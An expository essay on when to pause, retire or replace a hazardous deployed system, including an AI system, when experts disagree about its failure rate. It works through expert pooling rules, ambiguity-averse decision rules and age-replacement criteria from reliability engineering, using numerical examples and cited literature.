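# When to retire or pause a deployed AI system if experts disagree about its rate of catastrophic failure

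## What is being decided, and how disagreement enters

Engineers and economists have long studied when to take a useful but dangerous system out of service. The owner of an ageing reactor, an airline with an old airframe, and a company whose AI system thousands of customers use every day all face this question. Each month, the system earns something but might also do enormous damage. If everyone agreed on the monthly chance of that damage, the operator could settle most of the matter with arithmetic. The decision is harder when competent people's estimates of that chance differ by a factor of a hundred and neither side can persuade the other.

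An operator can keep the system running, pause it with the option to resume, retire it permanently, or replace it with a new system.

The operator's reason to stop is the risk of a catastrophic failure, meaning a failure whose loss is very large compared with the benefit of running the system for one period. The usual measure of this risk is the hazard rate, which is the chance of failure per unit of time, given that no failure has happened yet. A machine with a constant hazard rate of 1 percent a month has a 1 percent chance of failing in each month it reaches, so it has about a 37 percent chance of running for 100 months without failing.

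### One system, two experts

Suppose a system yields 1 unit of benefit a month and a catastrophe costs 500. Two experts, equally well qualified, agree that the hazard rate is constant and agree on nothing else. The pessimist puts it at 1 percent a month, or one catastrophe in about eight years of running. The optimist puts it at 0.01 percent, or one in about 830 years. (The example is the author's own, and so are all the calculations made with it.)

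If the true hazard rate is h, a month of running the system is worth 1 − 500h on average, and a month without it is worth 0. Running it is therefore worthwhile when h is below 1/500, or 0.2 percent. Both experts' estimates are far from this threshold. The operator would lose an average of 4 units a month if the pessimist is right and gain 0.95 if the optimist is right.

The same choice appears in the nuclear safety literature. In *Risk Analysis and Decision Theory*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2015) take the question of whether to license a new nuclear plant from Howard (1988). Licensing gives society a benefit of *a* if the plant works and *a* − *c* if it fails, while refusal gives *b* in either case. Licensing therefore has the higher expected benefit when the chance of failure is below (*a* − *b*)/*c*. Setting *a* = 1, *c* = 500 and *b* = 0 gives the monthly choice above.

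The question of when to retire a system arises only if its hazard rate or benefit changes with age, or if the operator learns something. If the operator knew the hazard rate, and neither it nor the benefit ever changed, the choice would be the same every month, so the operator should either stop the system immediately or run it forever. A pause would lose the benefit of the missed months, and it can be worthwhile only if something changes in the meantime. Replacing the system with an identical one would leave the hazard rate the same and add the cost of a new machine.

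Considering a single month is still enough to show where disagreement affects the decision, but it leaves out the value of learning, which can matter a great deal. A month without a catastrophe is evidence for the optimist's estimate, so an operator who counts what it will learn may be right to run a system even if its expected harm exceeds its expected benefit for that month alone.

### Risk and ambiguity

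An operator who knows that the hazard rate is 0.2 percent faces risk. It knows the odds of a catastrophe this month, but not whether one will occur. An operator whose two experts disagree about the rate also does not know which probability is right, and decision theorists call this further ignorance ambiguity. Safety engineers make the same distinction in different terms. As Borgonovo and colleagues explain, aleatory uncertainty is the randomness of the world under a given model, and epistemic uncertainty is doubt about which model is true.

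Ellsberg (1961) gave the standard demonstration that people treat known and unknown probabilities differently. Two urns each hold 100 balls, black or white. The first has 50 of each colour, and the second has an unknown mix. A player wins one euro for naming the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of her choice. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on the first urn than on the second. No single probability of drawing black from the second urn can explain this. Someone who would rather bet on black from the first urn must think black is less than 50 percent likely in the second, and the same reasoning applies to white, but the two probabilities must add up to 100 percent. The preference for known over unknown probabilities is called ambiguity aversion. Many experiments have confirmed it, according to the survey *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa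 and Marinacci, 2011).

Black and white are interchangeable in the second urn, so people may be inclined to call the chance 50 percent. Gilboa and Marinacci point out that a question such as whether the globe will warm by four degrees within ten years has no such symmetry. There is too much information to treat the possibilities as equally likely, but not enough to single out one probability. Even plentiful data may not help. Gilboa and Marinacci entered the details of one imaginary 70-year-old smoker into five medical websites and got chances of heart disease between 25 and 53 percent. The operator's experts are much further apart, at 1 percent and 0.01 percent. Nothing makes those two figures interchangeable, so an operator who gives each expert half the weight is following a convention.

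### Two averages, two decisions

Most operators will want to average the experts anyway. There are two common ways to do it. A linear pool is a weighted arithmetic average of the probabilities. If w is the weight on the pessimist,

pooled hazard = w × 1% + (1 − w) × 0.01%.

With equal weights this gives 0.505 percent. A month of running then loses about 1.5 units, and the operator retires the system.

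A geometric pool is a weighted geometric average, calculated by raising each expert's probability to the power of that expert's weight and multiplying the results. With equal weights, this is the square root of 1% × 0.01%, or 0.1%. The result must then be rescaled so that the probabilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe add up to one, but here that only raises it to 0.1004%. A month of running now gains half a unit, so the operator keeps the system running. The decision has changed only because the kind of average has changed, since the experts and their weights are the same in both cases.

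The case for the linear pool over a geometric mean is that it gives the failure rate an operator should expect if one of the experts is right and each is equally likely to be. *Setting environmental policy when experts disagree* (Athanassoglou and Bosetti, 2014) uses the equal-weight version as its benchmark and states that assumption explicitly. If the pessimist were right about the systems of 1,000 operators and the optimist about those of another 1,000, the 2,000 operators together would suffer about ten catastrophes a month, at a cost of about 5,000 units, and earn 2,000.

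An advantage of the geometric pool is that it gives the same answer whether the operator pools the experts' opinions before or after accounting for new evidence. Suppose a warning sign appears that both experts think is ten times as likely before a catastrophe as at other times, so each multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten. The operator can pool the old opinions and then adjust for the sign, or wait for the experts to revise their opinions and then pool them. The linear pool gives 4.8 percent if the operator pools first and 4.6 percent if the experts revise first, while the geometric pool gives 1.0 percent either way. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, calls this independence from order commutativity and credits Molavi and colleagues (2018) and Dietrich (2021) with deriving the geometric pool from it.

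Yang thinks it is a bad property to insist on, and gives a good example. Alice is 90 percent confident that there is no disease outbreak and gives 10 percent to a mild one. Bob is certain that there is a severe one. Both then learn that there is an outbreak, so Alice is now certain that it is mild, while Bob is still certain that it is severe. Someone who meets them only now has no reason to trust one more than the other, but someone who heard their earlier opinions has reason to trust Alice less, because she gave an outbreak only a 10 percent chance. The linear pool applies this discount automatically. Averaging the original opinions equally and then updating on the news gives "mild" a probability of 9 percent (the author's calculation), while averaging the revised opinions gives it 50 percent.

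Yang therefore applies the requirement only to cases where the experts agreed on the probability of everything the news has ruled out. The order should not matter in those cases, because the news gives no evidence about which expert predicts better. This weaker requirement yields the linear pool when combined with two conditions that make the decision-maker respect unanimous experts and with Savage's sure-thing principle, under which the ranking of two options cannot depend on the cases where both have the same outcome. The full requirement, combined with the same two unanimity conditions, allows only rules that always adopt one fixed expert's opinion. Using the geometric pool therefore means giving up some respect for unanimity.

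The two pools also respond differently to a single extreme expert, which matters more for safety. If the optimist revises from 0.01 percent down to 0.0001 percent, the linear pool barely moves, from 0.505 to 0.50005 percent, while the geometric pool drops tenfold. If the optimist declares the catastrophe impossible, the geometric pool is zero whatever anyone else thinks, so one overconfident expert can remove the case for a pause. The linear pool has the opposite weakness. With equal weights it never falls below half the pessimist's figure, so one alarmist can stop nearly any deployment.

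For an operator who wants the expected loss of one month, the linear pool seems better, because that loss depends on the average hazard. The case for the geometric pool is stronger if the two experts are making noisy guesses at the same quantity, each as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, because it is then the natural middle. Even then, the operator's expected loss depends on the average hazard, which is higher than the middle one when errors have that shape.

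Averaging the experts' estimates can produce a figure that none of them believes. In an example Athanassoglou and Bosetti credit to a referee, one expert thinks a tank of water is freezing and another thinks it is boiling, so the average opinion is that it is lukewarm, which both reject. This does not matter when the only choice is whether to run or retire the system. It would matter if the operator were choosing the size of a safeguard, because one built for an average hazard of half a percent may be too weak if the pessimist is right and a waste of money if the optimist is right.

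All this assumes that the experts' estimates get equal weight. Under the linear pool, the pessimist's estimate must get a weight of about 19 percent to stop the system, and under the geometric pool it must get about 65 percent. If the weight is between those figures, the choice of pool determines whether the system is stopped.

### Rules for an operator who will not average

Some decision theorists would let the operator decide without pooling the experts' estimates into a single probability, or at least do more than average them. Three of their rules are widely used.

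The maxmin rule is to judge each option by the expert under whom it does worst, and then take the best option. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave it its modern foundation in 1989. In general terms, the value of an option f is

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

where C is the set of probabilities that the decision-maker takes seriously, u is utility, and E_P is the average under probability P. For the operator, running is worth the smaller of −4 and 0.95, which is −4. Retiring is worth 0 whoever is right. The operator retires.

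This rule doesn't weight the experts, so the answer would be the same if ninety-nine optimists faced one pessimist. Gilboa and Marinacci admit that it "seems almost paranoid" if C contains every probability that the evidence allows, but they argue that C need not be so large. The set is derived from the person's choices and reflects taste as well as information, so an operator may leave out an expert it considers a crank. Yang's milder version takes the minimum over a range of weights instead of over the experts. An operator who would give the pessimist a weight between 5 and 15 percent takes 15 percent as the worst case, values a month of running at +0.2, and keeps the system running. With a range of 10 to 30 percent, the value is −0.5 and the operator retires the system.

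The alpha-maxmin rule also looks at the best case. With a weight α on the worst expert,

V(run) = α × (−4) + (1 − α) × 0.95,

and running breaks even when α is about 19 percent. An operator with α equal to 1 follows the maxmin rule, and one with α equal to 0 listens only to good news.

In the smooth ambiguity model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji set out in 2005, the operator does weight the experts. But it first passes each expert's expected value through a concave function φ, so that bad verdicts count for more:

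V(run) = w × φ(−4) + (1 − w) × φ(0.95), to compare with φ(0).

If φ(x) = −exp(−x), then φ(−4) is about −54.6, φ(0.95) is about −0.39 and φ(0) is −1. A weight of about 1.1 percent on the pessimist's view is now enough to stop the system, compared with 19 percent under plain expected value. An operator who is 95 percent confident that the optimist is right would therefore run the system under expected value but retire it under this rule.

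| Rule, with equal weights or α = ½ | Value of a month of running | Decision | Weight on the pessimist (or α) at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, linear pool | −1.5 | retire | 19% |
| Expected value, geometric pool | +0.5 | run | 65% |
| Maxmin | −4.0 | retire | none enters |
| Alpha-maxmin | −1.5 | retire | 19% |
| Smooth, φ(x) = −exp(−x), converted back into units of benefit | −3.3 | retire | 1.1% |

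If φ(x) = −(1/λ)exp(−λx), the parameter λ sets how averse to ambiguity the decision-maker is. As λ approaches zero, the rule becomes expected value, and as λ grows without limit, it becomes maxmin over every expert with a positive weight. Borgonovo and colleagues use λ to define when a risk is acceptable. If a plant is acceptable on the averages but not in the worst case, the verdict changes at one value of λ, and people on either side of that value will disagree about the plant even if they agree on every probability. For the operator who gives the pessimist a weight of 5 percent, the verdict changes at a λ of about 0.54.

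The smooth rule's answer depends on how long a period the decision covers. If the operator commits for a year instead of a month, with the system stopping at the first catastrophe, the experts' verdicts become roughly −45 and +11. Under expected value, the break-even weight hardly moves, from 19 to 20 percent. With φ(x) = −exp(−x), it falls from 1.1 percent to less than one in a billion billion, so the operator is in practice following the maxmin rule. Anyone who uses the smooth rule has to choose the decision period and the degree of aversion together, and justify both.

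### What one decision can reveal

The alpha-maxmin rule and the linear pool have the same value and the same break-even point in the table because, with two experts and one risky option, the worst case is always the pessimist's estimate and the best case is always the optimist's. α therefore has the same effect as w. An operator that retires its system might believe that the pessimist is right with a probability of one half, or it might have no view about the experts and give half the weight to the worst case out of temperament. Nobody can tell which from the decision, and the operator's own account of its reasons may not settle it either.

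An extra parameter does not help. Athanassoglou and Bosetti let the decision-maker start from equal weights and stray from them by at most a distance b, then apply α to the worst and best cases within that limit. For two experts b runs from 0 to about 0.71. Since the value of running is linear in the weights, the whole apparatus boils down to a single effective weight on the pessimist:

½ + (2α − 1) × b/√2.

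At the largest b, the effective weight equals α. For any b below about 0.44, it stays above 19 percent even if α is zero, so the operator retires the system whatever its temperament. The model is therefore useful as a robustness check, one of the uses its designers propose, but it does not reveal the operator's temperament. Gilboa and Marinacci report a related difficulty in the general theory. When α is strictly between 0 and 1, it is surprisingly hard to identify the set of probabilities the person has in mind.

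A second choice can separate an operator's beliefs from its temperament. Suppose a neighbouring firm runs an identical system, and somebody offers the operator a contract that costs 1 unit a month and pays 500 if the neighbour's system fails. The contract's expected value is the opposite of that of running the system, +4 if the pessimist is right and −0.95 if the optimist is. An operator who averages and gives the pessimist 90 percent will retire its own system and sign the contract. An operator with an α of 90 percent will also retire its system but turn the contract down, because the worst case for the contract is that the optimist is right. Any operator with an α above about 81 percent will refuse both, which no pooling weight can produce. Gilboa and Marinacci describe the same pattern in finance, from work by Dow and Werlang (1992). If an asset gains or loses 1, and the chance of a gain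 is somewhere between 40 and 60 percent, an investor who follows the maxmin rule values both the asset and a bet against it at −0.2, and takes neither.

People seem to react to disagreeing experts as they do to Ellsberg's second urn. Yang cites studies from 1985, 1992 and 2007 as evidence that people perceive ambiguity when they find it hard to combine conflicting information from different sources. Athanassoglou and Bosetti cite an experiment by Baillon and colleagues in which subjects given inconclusive expert judgments appear to have reasoned in line with models of ambiguity aversion. These were people in experiments rather than directors running a plant, but an operator who hears 1 percent from one expert and 0.01 percent from another will probably not treat the hazard as a known 0.505 percent, even if somebody has averaged the two estimates.

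### Whether the caution is counted twice

Whether the operator ought to feel that way is a separate question. Bayesians hold that one should express every uncertainty as a single probability and then maximise expected utility. Kaplan and Garrick, whose 1981 definition of risk is a foundation of modern safety analysis, took this view. Borgonovo and colleagues quote them as holding that someone with too little data can rely only on probability.

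Bayesians object that ambiguity aversion penalizes the system twice for the same danger. The loss of 500 already accounts for the size of the catastrophe, and if the operator minds large losses more than in proportion, its utility function should make that number larger. The pooled hazard of 0.505 percent, about fifty times the optimist's figure, already accounts for the chance that the pessimist is right. Passing the verdicts through a concave function adds a second penalty, the 1.8-unit difference between −1.5 and −3.3 in the table, and a Bayesian will ask what justifies it.

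In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) also object that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must accept behaviour most economists would call absurd, such as paying attention to irrelevant sunk costs or avoiding information. A rule that can lead someone in charge of a hazardous system to decline a free test has a serious defect.

Gilboa and Marinacci respond to the demand for a single probability by asking where it would come from. The operator may accept from Savage's axioms that it should have one, but the axioms do not determine which. If there were good reasons for giving the pessimist a weight of 50 percent rather than 10, other people would share them, and the figure would be something like an objective probability. If there are none, the operator is basing a weighty decision on an arbitrary number. Gilboa and Marinacci think it more rational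 to admit ignorance "than to pretend that one knows what cannot be known." On this view the maxmin rule does not count caution twice, because there was never a pooled hazard to add caution to. Borgonovo and colleagues lean the same way on catastrophes, and allow that aversion to epistemic uncertainty may then be normatively compelling.

The reply works well against the claim that rational people must have a single probability. It works less well as a defense of the smooth model, because the operator must assign weights to the experts before applying φ. Gilboa and Marinacci themselves count this as a drawback of the model. An operator who can defend a weight of 5 percent can calculate the pooled hazard, and the Bayesian may fairly ask why the operator does not use that.

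The objection is also right that padding is common. Safety analysts often report a deliberately high figure to be on the safe side. Suppose the pessimist's best guess was 0.3 percent a month, and the 1 percent included an added margin. With the best guess, the equal linear pool comes to 0.155 percent, which is below the threshold, so the operator runs the system at a gain of about 0.2 units a month. Under the smooth rule, the operator is almost exactly indifferent. With the padded figure, the operator retires the system under both rules, and the smooth rule also applies its exponential to the margin. An operator who intends to use a cautious rule therefore needs to ask its experts explicitly for their best guesses.

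## A machine replaced many times, or only once

Suppose now that the experts agree on the hazard rate, and that it rises as the system ages, as it does for a bearing or a turbine blade. The operator still has to decide how long to run the system. Engineers have had a standard way of answering this since about 1960, but the answer depends on whether another machine will follow as well as on the machine itself.

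The example in this section is a machine whose hazard rate at an age of t months is

h(t) = 2t/10,000 per month.

A new machine has zero hazard, and the hazard rises in proportion to its age, reaching 0.2 percent a month at 10 months, 1 percent at 50 months and 2 percent at 100 months. The chance of surviving to age t is S(t) = exp(−t²/10,000), which is a Weibull distribution with a shape of 2 and a scale of 100 months. A machine that runs until it fails lasts about 89 months on average. The machine earns 1 unit a month. A planned replacement costs 10, and a failure costs 60, of which 10 pays for the new machine and 50 is damage. Damage of 50 is small for a catastrophe, but the formulas work for any figure. The example and its calculations are the author's own unless a source is named.

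This machine meets the two conditions that Kamins and McCall (1962), in *Rules for Planned Replacement of Aircraft and Missile Parts*, require before replacing a working part can be worthwhile. The part's failure rate must rise with time, and a failure in service must cost more than a planned replacement.

### An endless series of machines

Barlow and Hunter (1960), in *Optimum Preventive Maintenance Policies*, looked for the maintenance policy that keeps equipment working for the largest share of a long period. They showed that the same solutions also minimise cost once the terms are suitably reinterpreted. Under their policy for a single machine, now known as age replacement, the operator replaces each machine when it fails or reaches a fixed age T, whichever comes first.

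Let c1 be the cost of a planned replacement, c2 the cost of a failure, and F(T) the chance that a machine fails before age T. Each machine then costs c1 + (c2 − c1)F(T) on average. Its average time in service, M(T), is the integral of S(t) from 0 to T. Over an endless series of identical machines, the cost per month settles at the average cost of a machine divided by its average time in service:

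C(T) = [c1 + (c2 − c1)F(T)] / M(T).

The long-run criterion is to choose the T that makes C(T) lowest.

To find it, consider raising T by a small amount. This affects only the machines that survive to age T. For each of them, the extra time in service brings an expected extra cost of (c2 − c1)h(T) per month, because a failure costs c2 − c1 more than the planned replacement it pre-empts. If that is below the average cost C(T), the extra time pulls the average down, just as a low mark pulls down a student's average. If it is above, the average rises. The best age is therefore where the two are equal:

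(c2 − c1)h(T) = C(T).

Multiplying both sides by M(T) and rearranging gives the usual form of the condition,

h(T)M(T) − F(T) = c1/(c2 − c1).

Aven and Dekker (1997), in *A useful framework for optimal replacement models*, prove that for a large family of replacement problems, the best time to replace a machine is when marginal cost equals average cost. The rule is practical because the operator only has to look one step ahead, keeping the machine as long as the next month's expected extra cost is below the best achievable average and replacing it after that.

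In the example, c1/(c2 − c1) is 10/50, or 0.2, and the condition holds at about 45 months. A machine replaced at that age has a 19 percent chance of failing first and spends 42.5 months in service on average, so the series costs about 0.45 units a month. The hazard at 45 months is 0.91 percent a month, and multiplying it by 50 also gives about 0.45. Waiting for every machine to fail would cost 0.68 units a month.

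The monthly benefit does not affect the choice of replacement age, because the operator always has a machine running and earns the same 1 unit a month at any replacement age. The benefit matters only for deciding whether to run the series at all.

### The cost of one machine's life

The long-run criterion assumes that the operator will keep replacing identical machines at the same age forever. *A Bayesian perspective on some replacement strategies* (Mazzuchi and Soyer, 1996) proposes a different criterion for operators who update their beliefs about how long machines last. Under this one-cycle criterion, the operator minimises the expected cost per month over the life of a single machine. The cost per month is c2/X if the machine fails at age X, before T, and c1/T if it reaches T.

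Consider again a machine that has reached T, and suppose the operator keeps it slightly longer. With a chance of h(T) per month it fails, and its cost per month jumps from c1/T to c2/T. If it survives, the planned replacement is spread over a longer life, which lowers the cost per month at a rate of c1/T². These effects balance when (c2 − c1)h(T)/T = c1/T², or

T h(T) = c1/(c2 − c1).

In the example this is 2T²/10,000 = 0.2, so T is about 32 months.

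The one-cycle age is always earlier than the long-run age when the hazard rises steadily. *Nonparametric adaptive age replacement with a one-cycle criterion* (Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen, 2007) gives a short proof. Both conditions have the same right-hand side, c1/(c2 − c1), but the left-hand side is h(T)M(T) − F(T) for the long-run criterion and T h(T) for the one-cycle criterion. A machine that may fail before T spends less than T in service on average, so M(T) is less than T. Since F(T) is also positive, the long-run side is smaller than the one-cycle side. Both sides start at zero and rise with T, so the one-cycle side reaches c1/(c2 − c1) first. In the example, the one-cycle side reaches 0.2 at 32 months, when the long-run side is about 0.1. The proof requires the average of 1/X to be finite, so failures very early in life must be rare enough.

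*Age Replacement Under Alternative Cost Criteria* (Ansell, Bendell and Humble, 1984) showed that when the hazard rises, the one-cycle replacement age is no later than the long-run age. This order seems to hold more widely. Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen simulated 6,000 sets of failure times and calculated both ages from the data without assuming a rising hazard. The one-cycle age was never later than the long-run age, although in some settings the two were often equal.

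How much the choice matters depends on how sharply the machine wears out. Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen, in *On optimality criteria for age replacement* (2006), compare the two criteria when a failure costs ten times as much as a planned replacement. With a Weibull scale of 100 months, a machine with weak wear-out (a shape of 1.2) should be replaced at 14 months under the one-cycle criterion and at 69 under the long-run one. With very sharp wear-out (a shape of 10), both criteria give 64 months.

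They also calculated the best replacement age for a limited number of cycles, by minimising the expected cost per month over the next two machines, the next three, and so on. For a shape of 2 and the same costs, the age is 23.6 months for one cycle, 30.0 for two, 31.4 for three and 33.7 for an endless series. Planning for a second machine therefore moves the best age most of the way to its long-run value.

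### A system with no successor

Now suppose the operator will never replace the machine, so its benefit ends when it is retired or fails. A planned retirement costs nothing, since there is no new machine to buy, and a failure costs only the damage, L = 50.

With b for the monthly benefit, running the machine until age T is worth

V(T) = b M(T) − L F(T)

on average. If the machine has survived to T, keeping it for a little longer earns b per month and risks L h(T) per month. The operator should retire it when these are equal:

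h(T) = b/L.

This generalizes the earlier one-month threshold of 1/500. A rising hazard eventually crosses the threshold, which gives a date. In the example, b/L is 2 percent a month, which the hazard reaches at exactly 100 months.

The three rules compare the same quantity, the expected extra cost of running for another month, with three different benchmarks.

| Criterion | Benchmark for 50 × h(T), per month | Age | Chance of failing first | Cost per month if used for an endless series |
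|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-cycle | planned replacement spread over the life so far, 10/T = 0.32 | 32 months | 10% | 0.48 |
| Long-run | average cost of the series, 0.45 | 45 months | 19% | 0.45 |
| No successor | monthly benefit, 1.00 | 100 months | 63% | 0.56 |

A 63 percent chance of failure looks reckless, and it is right only if the whole loss from a failure is 50, so that 50 months of good service would make up for it. An operator who would not accept that chance probably thinks the loss is larger. With a loss of 500, the rule gives 10 months and a 1 percent chance of failure.

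### Why "one-off" can mean earlier or later

The term "one-off" covers two different problems, so an operator told to treat its system as a one-off might retire it at 32 months or at 100.

At 45 months, the old machine still earns 1 unit a month against an expected loss of 0.45, for a net gain of 0.55. If replacements are available, an endless series of machines also averages 0.55 a month, so keeping the old one longer means giving up something better. If no replacement is available, the alternative is zero, and the old machine's net gain stays above that until month 100. In that case, retiring it at 45 months would reduce its expected lifetime value from 43 units to 33.

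The old machine competes with its successors only for time. Suppose the operator has five machines, will never get more, and has no deadline or impatience. Running the first one longer then takes nothing away from the other four. The operator still has those four whether the first machine fails or retires, but failure costs 50 more than retirement. The best retirement age is then 100 months for each of the five.

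Only the no-successor age depends on the benefit. In the example it is 100 times b, so the two ages are equal if the machine earns 0.45 a month. At that benefit, an endless series of machines only just covers its costs. If the machine earned any less, the operator would not buy another. So whenever a series is worth continuing, its last machine should run longer than the ones before.

The one-cycle criterion gives an early date for a different reason. It still assumes that the operator pays for a planned replacement at the end, but it averages each machine's cost per month instead of dividing total cost by total time. A short life therefore counts as much as a long one. Suppose one machine fails after 1 month, at a cost of 60, and another gets a planned replacement after 99 months, at a cost of 10. The operator has paid 70 units over 100 months, or 0.7 a month. But the first machine cost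 60 a month and the second about 0.1, so the average of the two is about 30. Early failures raise this average so much that an operator who minimises it will replace machines while they are young.

In the example, this has about the same effect as doubling the damage. The long-run criterion would also give 32 months if the extra damage from a failure, compared with a planned replacement, were about 102 instead of 50.

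### When the hazard does not rise

If the hazard is a constant h, a new machine is no safer than the old one, and the long-run condition reflects this. The average time in service is then F(T)/h, so h M(T) − F(T) is zero at every age and never reaches c1/(c2 − c1). The cost per month simplifies to

C(T) = c1/M(T) + (c2 − c1)h,

which falls as T rises. The operator should wait for the failure.

Age is irrelevant under the no-successor rule too, because a constant hazard never crosses b/L.

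If the failure rate is falling, the case for planned replacement is weaker still. Denardo and Fox (1966) prove in *Nonoptimality of Planned Replacement in Intervals of Decreasing Failure Rate* that the best age to replace a machine is never one at which its failure rate is falling, whether the operator minimises average or discounted cost.

Many systems have a hazard that falls at first, as early faults are found, and then rises. *On the Marginal Cost Approach in Maintenance* (Frenk, Dekker and Kleijn, 1997) shows that the long-run rule is safe to use on them. If the marginal cost first falls and then rises, it does not reach the average cost until an optimal replacement age, so a high early hazard does not trigger replacement too soon. The rule h = b/L can trigger retirement too soon, because a new system's hazard may start above b/L, drop below it and rise above it again years later. The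 right date is the second crossing, unless the early danger outweighs everything the system would earn later. An operator who only checks whether the hazard exceeds b/L will retire the system in its first month.

The one-cycle criterion can recommend early replacement even for a machine that barely wears out. Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen derive a formula for its replacement age when lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution. With the costs in the example, and the scale still 100 months, that age approaches 20 months as wear-out disappears, while the long-run age goes to infinity. If the hazard is exactly constant, the criterion gives no answer, because so many machines fail almost immediately, with enormous costs per month, that the one-cycle cost is infinite at every age. An operator whose system barely ages should therefore be suspicious of a short one-cycle age.

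The 2017 survey *Age replacement models* challenges the established view that units with a constant hazard should be replaced only when they fail. In the framework that Aven and Dekker use, the hazard multiplied by the cost of a failure has to rise to justify replacing a unit before it fails, so a constant hazard can still justify retirement if failures become more damaging. Although software does not wear out as a bearing does, the damage an AI system could do may grow as its users give it more authority, and its hazard may rise as attackers learn its weaknesses. The same formulas apply, with time in service in place of wear.

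### When a failure ends the series

So far, a failure has meant a loss of 60 units, after which the operator installs a new machine. Replacement might be impossible after the worst failures. A reactor accident can close a whole industry, and a bad enough AI failure might leave nobody to deploy the next system. Suppose a failure in the example still does 50 units of damage, but the operator can never run another machine afterwards.

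Let W be the expected net value of the series from the moment a new machine starts. At age T, the operator can replace the machine and obtain W − c1. If the machine fails instead, the operator loses L and also loses that future. The best age is therefore where

h(T) = b/(L + W − c1).

This is the no-successor rule with the lost future added to the damage. W depends in turn on the replacement age. Each machine earns b M(T) on average, has a chance F(T) of ending everything, and otherwise leads to a planned replacement, so

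W = [b M(T) − L F(T) − c1 S(T)] / F(T).

W peaks at about 208, at a replacement age of about 20 months. Putting 208 into the rule gives a hazard of 1/248, or 0.4 percent a month, which matches the hazard at 20 months. Each machine then has a 4 percent chance of failing, and the series lasts about 42 years on average. If the operator kept to the long-run age of 45 months, the series would be worth only 134.

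Making failure terminal thus cuts the replacement age from 45 months to 20, even though the immediate damage is the same. However, this result is sensitive to discounting, because most of the 208 units would arrive decades from now. If the operator discounts the future at 1 percent a month, or faces a 1 percent monthly chance that demand for the machine will disappear for an unrelated reason, W drops to about 47 and the replacement age rises to 36 months. The same discount rate raises the ordinary long-run age only from 45 months to 49, and leaves the no-successor age at exactly 100. Anyone who argues for early replacement because a catastrophe would end the series therefore has to defend an estimate of how long the series would otherwise have lasted.

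The result also depends on new machines being safe. In the example, a new machine has no hazard, so frequent replacement keeps the hazard close to zero. If each new machine were dangerous in its first month, replacing machines every 20 months would expose the operator to that danger more often than replacing them later, and the best replacement age could be much higher. If the hazard were constant, there would again be no reason to replace a machine because of its age, however severe the failure.

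### Which criterion fits which operator

Mazzuchi and Soyer, as reported by Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen, argue that the long-run criterion is inconsistent with the plans of an operator who learns from each machine. Such an operator intends to change the replacement age as it learns, but the long-run formula gives the cost of using one age forever. On this argument, the operator should judge each decision only over the machine it concerns. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-horizon maintenance under geometric-process models*, adopt the one-cycle criterion on similar grounds. They consider long-run averages useful when conditions are roughly stable and the planning horizon is long, but note that in practice operators often revise their decisions after each new observation.

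An operator will revise its policy after this machine, but that does not justify the one-cycle criterion. The operator still expects to have a next machine, and keeping the old one longer delays it. A consistent model would include both the later machines and the policy revisions, which is much harder. The one-cycle criterion is easier because it leaves the later machines out. It also averages the machines' individual costs per month, which learning gives no reason to do. Even if the operator changes the replacement age every time, its cost per month over many machines is still the total cost divided by the total time.

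The one-cycle criterion is also sensitive to early failures, about which operators have the least data. Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen give an example with five observed failures, at ages 4, 6, 10, 11 and 15, where a failure costs ten times as much as a planned replacement. The best replacement age is about 4, when the first failure occurred, under the long-run criterion, but 2.15 under the one-cycle criterion, earlier than any of the observed failures. To get the one-cycle result, they had to assume a distribution for failures before age 4. They acknowledge that this assumption influences the result, though less so as data accumulate.

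The long-run criterion assumes a series of identical replacements. Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen point out that over long periods costs may change, and manufacturers may redesign the units, which changes their lifetimes. The assumption also fails for an operator whose next system will be a different model. The criterion is still a reasonable approximation if the next model will be about as valuable and as safe as the present one, because the best time to replace a system depends on how much a month with its successor is worth. The operator should replace the present system earlier than the formula suggests if the successor will be much better, and later if it will be worse.

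For an operator with successors, choosing the wrong one of these two criteria has little effect on cost but a larger effect on safety. Replacing machines at 32 months instead of 45 raises the long-run cost by about 6 percent, from 0.45 to 0.48 a month, and the operator would suffer a failure about every 27 years instead of every 19. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in the air-conditioning failures of a Boeing 720. At one point in the aircraft's history, two replacement ages had estimated costs within about 8 percent of each other, but the unit's chance of surviving to the planned replacement was 91 percent with one and 67 percent with the other.

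When the cost curve is this flat, an operator who doubts its estimate of the damage has good reason to choose the earlier age. But it would do better to use a higher damage figure in the long-run formula than to adopt the one-cycle criterion just because it gives an earlier age, since other people can inspect and dispute the damage figure.

The no-successor rule needs the fewest inputs. It uses only the present hazard, the present benefit and the loss, with no forecast of the successor's lifetime and no discount rate. But the operator must be sure that nothing will follow. Suppose the operator could retire the system and put the same staff and computers to another use that earns v a month without the risk. The benefit of keeping the system is then b − v, and the threshold falls to (b − v)/L. If v is 0.5 in the example, the retirement age falls from 100 months to 50. An operator that treats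 its system as irreplaceable when an adequate substitute is available will run it far too long.

All three criteria assume that the lifetime distribution is known, so they leave out the value of what the operator might learn by waiting. Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen suggest that this value may sometimes justify delaying a planned replacement. If the machine keeps working, the operator may have been too pessimistic about the whole series, and if it fails, the operator pays more now but can plan better for the machines that follow.

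## A machine whose lifetime is disputed

An operator who knows how its machines fail can calculate the best age to replace them. If its experts disagree about how the machines fail, a dislike of ambiguity can lead the operator to replace them earlier, as a precaution, but in some disputes it leads the operator to replace them later or never.

As before, a planned replacement costs 10, a failure costs 60, and the machine earns 1 unit a month. The operator still wants the lowest long-run cost per month, C(T). All calculations without a named source are the author's own.

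### A dispute about how fast it wears out

Suppose both experts think the machine wears out, with a hazard that rises in proportion to its age. They disagree only about the characteristic life, the age by which 63 percent of machines would fail if nobody replaced them. The optimist says 100 months, as in the earlier example, and the pessimist says 50.

The pessimist believes everything happens twice as fast, so the best replacement age falls from about 45 months to about 23, and the lowest achievable cost doubles from 0.45 units a month to 0.91. The pessimist's estimate of the cost is higher than the optimist's at every replacement age, so an operator who follows the maxmin rule always uses the pessimist's figures and chooses 23 months. An operator who gives the two cost rates equal weight chooses about 29.

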